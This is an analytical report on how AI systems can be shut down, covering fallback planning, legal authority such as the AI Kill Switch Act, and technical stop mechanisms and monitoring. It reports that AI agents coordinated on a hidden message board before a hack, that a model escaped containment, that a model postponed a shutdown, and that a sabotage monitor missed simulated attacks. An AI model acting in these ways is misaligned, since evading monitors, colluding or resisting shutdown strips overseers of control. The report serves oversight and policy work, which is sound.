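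Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back, and expects serious conflict long before people lose all influence. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Their revolts show that people notice when machines displace them, but not that fighting back would keep them from losing influence.

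For now, the critics have the stronger argument, because states still need people and can still withdraw a model when their leaders want to, as the Pentagon did. People can keep dealing with problems as they emerge only if they keep the means to do without the system.

### Fallbacks, rehearsals and second suppliers

Writing a fallback procedure costs little, and most of the expense is in keeping people able to carry it out. If each of the payments office's 15 caseworkers spends one day a month on manual claims, that takes 180 working days a year, a little less than one full-time job. The office cut 140 jobs by automating, so the practice uses up less than 1% of the saving. The cost will rise as these caseworkers retire, because their successors will need to learn work that the office no longer does every day. The office should also record the caseworkers' results, since a gradual decline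 like the one in the Polish clinics is hard to notice without an earlier figure for comparison.

Procedures that nobody rehearses tend to fail. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting in London where 36 experts concluded that many organisations have never tested their response plans for AI incidents. Staff may have forgotten their training, and the organisation may not have mapped which teams depend on one another. Aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, have mandatory exercises.

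A full-day rehearsal at the payments office would add 960 claims to the queue, which the agents would clear in two and a half days. It would also have revealed the problem with the bank-details check. A hospital can't take such risks with its patients, so it might start with a discussion exercise, then switch off one service for ten minutes at a quiet time, with the AI ready to be switched back on. A rehearsal of a day or less can't show whether a fallback would last four weeks.

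The Pentagon chose a second supplier as its remedy. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and the June memorandum calls for models from multiple vendors, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Each extra model needs its own security approval, testing and training, but the customer can keep working if one supplier fails, falls behind or has to withdraw its models, as Anthropic did after an export-control order in June 2026.

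A second supplier gives less protection if both suppliers can fail together. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If they share a cloud provider whose failures take out both for 0.2% of the time, both are down at least 20 times as long, or about 18 hours a year. The second supplier may also lack the chips to serve everyone who switches to it on the same day. If both models share a dangerous flaw and officials have to stop them, only people or much simpler software can take over.

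Adding a second AI supplier can increase dependence on AI, because an organisation that feels protected against losing any one model has less reason to keep people who can do the work without AI.

Whether a fallback is worth paying for depends on how likely a shutdown is. Suppose a fallback costs $1 million a year and reduces the damage from a long outage from $50 million to $10 million. It pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is above 1 in 40 a year. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI accidents may become so common that the firms and countries best able to absorb them will overtake those that adopted AI first. In that case, operators would pay for fallbacks out of self-interest. If long outages stay rare, an operator without a fallback will look more efficient than its competitors with fallbacks until an outage happens.

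The operator also doesn't bear all the damage. When the payments office fails, most of the harm falls on people who can't pay their rent. If the office itself bears only a quarter of the $40 million that a fallback would save, it will want one only if the yearly chance of an outage is above 1 in 10. This is a good argument for the London meeting's recommendation that governments require companies to show, before they deploy a high-risk system, that they can respond to an incident.

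## Deciding who may order a shutdown, and when

An off switch and a rehearsed fallback are of little use if nobody knows who may order the shutdown. At the payments office, the manager can decide. But thousands of organisations may share one model, and people disagree about who should be able to shut it down for all of them. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that US lawmakers want kill switches (prepared ways of ordering a shutdown) but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, on what and when.

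### Who could hold the power

The developer knows the model best, is likely to see the first warning signs and can usually stop it fastest. But it loses income while the model is off and its rivals keep selling, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Withdrawing a model also takes it away from every customer. A customer such as the electricity operator can stop its own agents without affecting anyone else, and it knows better than the developer what would break if they stopped.

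A cloud provider controls the machines, so it can shut down a customer's model without the developer's cooperation. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business took the social network Parler offline over violent posts, with about a day's notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler returned about five weeks later with another host. A provider can therefore act quickly, but a customer that finds another host may come back. Providers also see little of what a customer's model is doing, and they may have several interests at once. Amazon, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing power, is a major investor in it and sells its own AI models.

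A national agency can act when a company won't, and it can weigh harm to people who are not the company's customers. But it depends on companies for most of its information, its orders have no legal force abroad, and it answers to politicians who may have their own reasons for wanting a company punished or protected.

Courts are more independent. A judge hears both sides and has to give reasons. But a judge can act only when somebody brings a case, and will rarely know enough about a model to decide a technical dispute within a few hours. So courts are better suited to reviewing a shutdown soon after it starts than to ordering one.

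No international body has the power to order an AI shutdown, though one would be the natural choice for a system that runs in a dozen countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often used as a model in proposals for such a body, inspects nuclear sites and reports violations but can't shut down a reactor. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, can each veto them.

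These powers can be combined. The operator and the developer could stop a system immediately on their own judgement, an agency could order it stopped if they refused, and a court could review that order within days. The United States had no such arrangement when it first needed one.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

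*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about the findings. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

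The order restricted one group of users, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Within hours, it therefore switched both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

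Anthropic later tested this claim and found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration. Anthropic stands to gain from this result, but the result is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the order prevented very little, because anyone who wanted this kind of help could get it elsewhere.

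The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

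The legal basis was also in doubt. Rozenshtein thinks the government probably relied on its export-control rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department can also use a letter to impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had done this for advanced chips but never for access to an AI model. A user of a hosted model never receives its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein still calls the legal theory plausible, because the information a model produces might count as controlled technology.

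Rozenshtein mainly criticises the government for acting without a standard, calling the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". No published rule specified how dangerous a bypass had to be, who had to confirm it, or what Anthropic could do to get the order lifted. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If the government is going to switch models on and off, Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days earlier. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

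A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. A lawsuit that takes months can't protect anyone during a shutdown this short, though a ruling might restrain the next order.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The White House then used export controls, which the article calls "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt people using the models to defend computer networks, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new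 GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), one supporter, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says the bill would fill a gap in the law, which does not guarantee that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down.

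The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill therefore excludes companies that use a model only internally, and it may also exclude new models. If "such technology" in the bill means one particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June, because that model had earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could close such gaps, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

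Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", which means one of the following, outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
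- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. These examples are much broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under the bill, an agent that ignored one instruction at a power station might qualify even if an engineer stopped it a minute later. That lets officials act early but gives them a lot of discretion. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, Kimi K3 postponed a verified shutdown request,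 which could count as interference in real use. A company with millions of agents might see such cases every day.

The power is narrow in another way. The Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that an incident has occurred; a forecast of one isn't enough. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because Amazon's researchers were testing the model and nobody alleged that it had escaped control.

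An emergency order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", wording that doesn't mention the disruption a shutdown could cause. The department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, which may provide for moving work to a backup system or an earlier model, but the bill doesn't repeat this duty for emergency orders.

A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify that it has. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order.

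Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the higher rate, a year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion, so a company that earned more than that from a system in that time would lose more by obeying the order than by paying the penalty. The department can also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which is a stronger threat.

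Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which is slow for an emergency law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists shorter deadlines elsewhere. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's law allows 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would set a seven-day deadline, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

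By the end of November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, supporters will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be in a stronger position because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in the Commerce Department instead. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes a new under secretary who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license outside auditors.

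### Europe, China and Britain

The EU's AI Act treats stopping a system as a matter of product safety. It requires developers of high-risk systems, including some that help run electricity and water supplies, to give human overseers "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe halt. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

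National authorities can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules. Under the Act, withdrawal only keeps a system from reaching new customers, so stopping one already in use requires a recall, which takes it out of service or disables it. The European Commission holds these powers for general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These procedures give companies more warning and chance to respond than Anthropic had in June. They suit a dangerous product better than an emergency that develops overnight, and they apply only to the EU market.

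China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. Guidelines for generative AI services followed in September. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should do in four phases, from preparation and monitoring to response and recovery. This gives Chinese officials an agreed way to grade an incident before arguing about the remedy, which the Americans lacked in June. But the guidelines are only advisory, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation still deals mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, with little preparation for a catastrophe.

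On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there would cover most leading developers. So far Britain has proposed only shared principles, which would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants those principles before a British AI law, so Britain may not have a dedicated shutdown power of its own for some time.

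### Attackers, politicians and copied weights

Critics of the Kill Switch Act argue that the switch would itself be dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article argues that a required off switch would likewise be a deliberate weakness in systems that banks and power grids depend on. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists make a similar case and favor rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

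The comparison with the chip is weaker than it sounds because the bill gives the government no key. The company must be able to stop its own model, and the government can order it to do so. Anthropic already had such a switch in June and used it within hours. Still, a control that can stop a model everywhere is an attractive target, and an intruder who used it could cut off hospitals and power companies from the model at the same time. Companies can reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, keeping the controls on a separate network and shutting down one region at a time. Customers with a working fallback also lose less, whether an official or a criminal stops the model.

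Political abuse is a more serious objection, because the June order gave people reason to suspect it. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, had publicly called Amodei a liar. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rasser says an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael was describing export controls as a way to discipline AI companies in general. The CyberScoop article also asks why any foreign government would run American agents that Washington can have switched off.

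Rasser replies that officials already have this power and use it without rules, so refusing to write any leaves companies less protected. He proposes a permanent agency to review the security of AI models, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry or politicians. This is a good argument for legislation, but the Kill Switch Act would only partly solve the problem. The bill leaves export controls in place, so an official could avoid its conditions by sending another letter under those controls. It also lets the same department decide that an incident has occurred, issue the order and reject the company's first appeal. An order would be harder to abuse if it expired after a week or two unless a court renewed it.

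The remaining objection is that an order to a company can't stop copies of a model that the company doesn't control. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Semafor adds that models might copy themselves or disable the shutdown switch. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the June restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available in other companies' models.

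In 'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year (2026), Lieu partly answers this by saying that models with unpublished weights are already carrying out unauthorised hacks. An order to the developer can still reach every legitimate copy of those models. Such an order works best before anyone has stolen the weights or another company has caught up, but the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest then.

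### How likely the danger has to be

Someone who has to decide on weak evidence can compare two mistakes. Let C be the cost of a needless shutdown, H the harm of failing to stop a system that turns out to be dangerous, and p the probability that it is dangerous. H counts only the harm that a shutdown would have prevented, beyond the cost of the shutdown itself. Stopping the system is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Leaving it on has an expected loss of pH. Stopping is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

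p > C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose H is $9.9 billion. If a needless shutdown costs $100 million, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 10, or 1%. If people have come to depend on the system and a needless shutdown costs $2 billion, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 11.9, or about 17%. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, officials should stop the first system and leave the second running, although the two are equally dangerous. Dependence therefore delays action even when everyone is reasonable. A fallback that makes a needless shutdown less costly lets people act on weaker evidence.

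The threshold also depends on who decides, because people tend to count the losses they will have to answer for. The table compares three decision-makers. The first counts all the losses. The second is a company that bears all the losses from a shutdown but only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. The third is an official who would be blamed for a catastrophe but feels only a tenth of the losses from a shutdown.

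| Who decides | Threshold if a needless shutdown costs $100 million | Threshold if it costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all losses | 1% | 17% |
| The company | 9% | 67% |
| The official | 0.1% | 2% |

The company would wait far too long to order a shutdown, and the official would order one far too soon. This is a reason to give the power to more than one party and to make each explain its decision to someone else. Real officials may also wait too long, though, if voters would blame them for a blackout and never learn about the disaster it prevented.

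The rule needs a probability, and in June the two sides couldn't even agree on whether the bypass mattered. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The score would give companies and officials the same facts to argue about, though it isn't a probability. The comparison with existing tools matters most for the rule, because H is close to zero if attackers can replace the stopped model with one that is just as good.

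### False alarms and irreversible harm

When dangerous systems are rare, even a good test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one system in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 systems, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones, so a flagged system has only a 9% chance of being dangerous. That is high enough to shut down a system if its threshold for shutdown is 1%, but not if it is 17%. A second test of the same quality would raise the chance to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but that is unlikely if both tests look for similar signs.

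A short pause is often the best response to a first alarm. If stopping the system for a day costs $10 million and prevents the harm during that day, the threshold for a pause is about 0.1%, even if a permanent shutdown would cost $2 billion. The operator can run the second test during the pause and then decide. US stock exchanges use a similar rule. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the main share index stops all trading for 15 minutes, and nobody has to prove that the fall was irrational. Brokers know the rule and the length of the halt in advance, whereas Anthropic's customers in June knew neither.

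Leaving the system on while checking it can be expensive if the operator might lose the ability to stop it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator loses its last working access during the day of the second test. With a 9% chance that the system is dangerous, leaving it on that day has an expected cost of 0.09 × 0.05 × $9.9 billion, or about $45 million, several times the cost of the pause. In the electricity scenario, repairs and expired logins gradually remove the ways of stopping the system, so this cost grows the longer people wait.

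Irreversible harm is a reason to act earlier, because people can restart a model from its preserved weights but can't undo a catastrophe. However, a shutdown can also do permanent damage. If it causes a blackout that kills hospital patients, those deaths belong in C.

The rule gives little guidance about the most extreme harms. If H is $10 trillion and C is $2 billion, the threshold is 0.02%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. For human extinction, H can be set so high that any suspicion would justify a shutdown, and anyone who wanted a system off could invent a suspicion. A law therefore needs to specify what evidence counts, such as proof that a model has interfered with its own shutdown or that independent testers have reproduced a dangerous capability. It also has to limit how long officials can keep a system off while they look for more evidence.

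Repeated false alarms waste working hours and can make later shutdowns harder. After three needless shutdowns, customers may move to a supplier that is harder to stop, and staff may check whether a fourth order is serious before they obey it.

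## Stopping the computation

Once someone with authority has ordered a shutdown, engineers have to choose what to switch off. They can end a single conversation, cut the electricity to a whole data centre, or act at several levels in between. A narrower stop interrupts less unrelated work but may miss part of the system.

### From one session to a whole building

The times in this table are rough, because they depend on how well the operator has prepared.

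| What the operator stops | Time needed | What else stops | Who has to cooperate | What can start it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session of an agent | Seconds | Almost nothing | The user or the operator | A user or controller that opens a new session |
| An agent's credentials | Seconds to about an hour | Other programs that share them | Whoever runs the services it logs in to | A spare credential, or staff who issue a new one |
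| A class of workloads, such as all training runs that use tools | Under a minute to hours | Harmless jobs of the same kind | The team that manages the computing cluster | Staff or tools that resubmit the jobs |
| All serving of a model | Minutes to hours | Every customer's work | The developer and each cloud company that hosts the model | A host or standby site that missed the order |
| A data centre's network links | Minutes | Other services there, and remote access for staff | Network engineers and cable companies | Failover to another site |
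| A data centre's power | Seconds, with staff on site | Everything in the building | Staff with access to the switches | Controllers, once the power returns |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that an agent uses to log in to other services. Taking them away leaves the model running but keeps it from acting through those services, though sometimes after a delay. Many services accept access tokens, which are temporary passes, without checking with the issuer. These tokens often last about an hour, so an agent may still be able to use one after the operator has closed its account.

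MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch that works partly at this level. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a customer can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that depends on the customer knowing about every credential the agent has.

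If an operator cuts a data centre's network links, the AI instances inside can't communicate with anything outside, but they can keep working on whatever they already have. The cut also locks out staff who work remotely. On 4 October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet, and engineers couldn't log in to fix it. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security measures slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours. An operator that plans to cut its links should have staff inside first.

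Cutting the power stops every instance in the building, but asking the electricity company to disconnect the site may not work. Large data centres have batteries and diesel generators that take over when the public supply fails, often with enough fuel for a day or more. Someone has to switch off the power inside the building, after the point where the backup supply connects. If the system runs at several sites, people have to do this at all of them, or automatic failover may move the work to a site that still has power. InfoQ's *Building Reliability into the Cloud* describes how to set up failover between regions that happens without paging a human.

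An engineer who knows which agent is misbehaving, and why, can end its session. When nobody knows how far a problem extends, it is safer to stop a whole class of work and restore the jobs one at a time.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure during training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

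The system relies on the fact that a long job has to request output from the model again and again. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of a job that has to stop.
2. The job makes its next request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission.
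4. The engine finds that the job has lost its permission and refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the engine stores recent permissions for a short time instead of looking them up each time. In 35 seconds, an agent that produces 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second could write another 3,500, enough for a few hundred lines of code. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

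Stopping the model's output doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent has started. An ordinary program that the agent launched earlier can keep running without more tokens from the model, so someone may have to find it and end it separately.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Public services such as ChatGPT have a more centralised design, and OpenAI says it already has ways to take their models offline.

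### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Most of the delay in stopping a research job will probably come before anyone orders the halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its models in stages. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as generating the output it checks.

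OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because responders don't have to prove that the model is dangerous before they stop it.

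In the slowest case that meets these targets, the alert takes 30 minutes, the responders use their full 30 minutes, and the halt takes 35 seconds. The job therefore runs for just over an hour, and the halt accounts for only 1% of that time. Making the halt instant would hardly help unless OpenAI also made the decision faster.

According to Axios, the company is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would also work if nobody responded to an alert at night. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring system can already pause a job directly if the risk is high enough. Some false alarms will therefore stop harmless jobs before anyone has looked at them, which for a research job usually means losing some time.

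### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI had to stop parts of its own research several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an early case, in which a model built for long tasks failed while staff were trying it out, in ways that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

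A much larger stop followed the Hugging Face hack in July. OpenAI paused output from frontier models in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored code execution fairly quickly in a more restricted form, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving its new Astra model. OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first.

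These stops came too late for Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. The company had closely monitored only what it called the "highest risk workloads". It says its new system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the system's designers knew what it had to catch, because OpenAI overhauled it after the hack.

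On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

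The escape and the response therefore lasted up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, responders should have paused the run no later than 45 minutes after the escape, about two hours sooner than they did. The monitoring worked, and someone was awake and had seen the alert. That person may have assumed the automatic shutdown had worked. An operator can guard against this by keeping the alert open until a separate check confirms that the job has stopped.

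OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the escaped model and planned a new run with better alignment training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. By then, the company had cut its frontier training off from the internet, which Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports. A job now stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This kind of stop failed in September, so OpenAI needs to test it regularly.

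Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety policy, which commits the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level for hacking. It continued some Astra training and evaluation that met its new security requirements, and paused the rest. This may be consistent with the policy, but OpenAI alone decided how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

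A company can evidently stop some of its most valuable research for a week or more at its own expense. Stopping a service that millions of people use would be harder, and neither pause interrupted public access to ChatGPT.

### What other companies have published

Being able to halt an AI system quickly doesn't help if nobody notices the attack. Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitoring can detect sabotage. Its system flags suspicious behaviour, can delay risky actions and alerts staff. Axios describes a test from the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 attacks. It missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. The attacks were simulated and meant to be difficult, so the results can't show how often real sabotage would succeed.

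When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevent the sort of misbehaviour that might require one. The test results give reason to doubt that it could rely on those safeguards. But Anthropic showed in June that it can stop serving a model everywhere, when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the government's order.

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down. The version released that month explains how Google would assess this risk but gives no figure for how quickly Google could stop a model.

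Cloud companies can stop a customer's work by suspending its account. Amazon's standard agreement lets it do so immediately if the customer's use creates a security risk. But the companies' technical systems are mostly designed to keep machines working. *Mission Control*, from the AI chip rental company CoreWeave, describes software that continuously checks the machines and automatically replaces unhealthy ones. A customer that wants to stop a model there therefore has to cancel its jobs as well as shut down the machines.

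### Chips that need a licence to run

All the controls so far require the operator or its cloud provider to cooperate. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed building a control into the chips themselves. According to Axios, each chip would stop working without a valid operating licence.

The licence could be a short message containing the chip's serial number and an expiry time, signed with the issuer's secret digital key. The chip would check the signature, run until the expiry time and then stop until it received a new licence. To shut down an AI system, the issuer would refuse to renew the licences of the chips running it, and nobody would have to reach the machines or send them a command.

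Suppose a licence lasts 24 hours and each chip renews it just as it expires. If the issuer starts refusing renewal at a random moment, a chip can run for at most 24 more hours, and for 12 on average. But if the renewal service breaks down, chips doing harmless work also stop, a quarter of them within six hours and all of them within 24.

Renewing licences earlier would protect against short breakdowns. If a licence lasts L hours and the chip renews it every R hours, the chip always has between L − R and L hours left. A breakdown shorter than L − R hours therefore doesn't stop the chip, but the chip also keeps running for L − R/2 hours on average after the issuer decides to stop it.

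| Licence lasts | Chip renews it | Average running time after refusal | Longest running time after refusal | Breakdown that stops no chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 hour | Up to 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | At expiry | 12 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23.5 hours | 24 hours | Up to 23 hours |
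| 7 days | Every day | 6.5 days | 7 days | Up to 6 days |

A licence that tolerates a breakdown in the renewal service also gives a dangerous system more time to run. If it lets hospitals keep working during a six-day failure, it also lets a dangerous system run for at least six days after the issuer refuses to renew.

Each instance of a large model usually needs several chips, so it stops sooner. If an instance needs eight chips whose 24-hour licences expire at random times, the first licence expires after 24 ÷ 9 hours on average, or 2 hours and 40 minutes. The operator could keep some instances running by regrouping the chips that still have licences, but no instances would be left after 24 hours.

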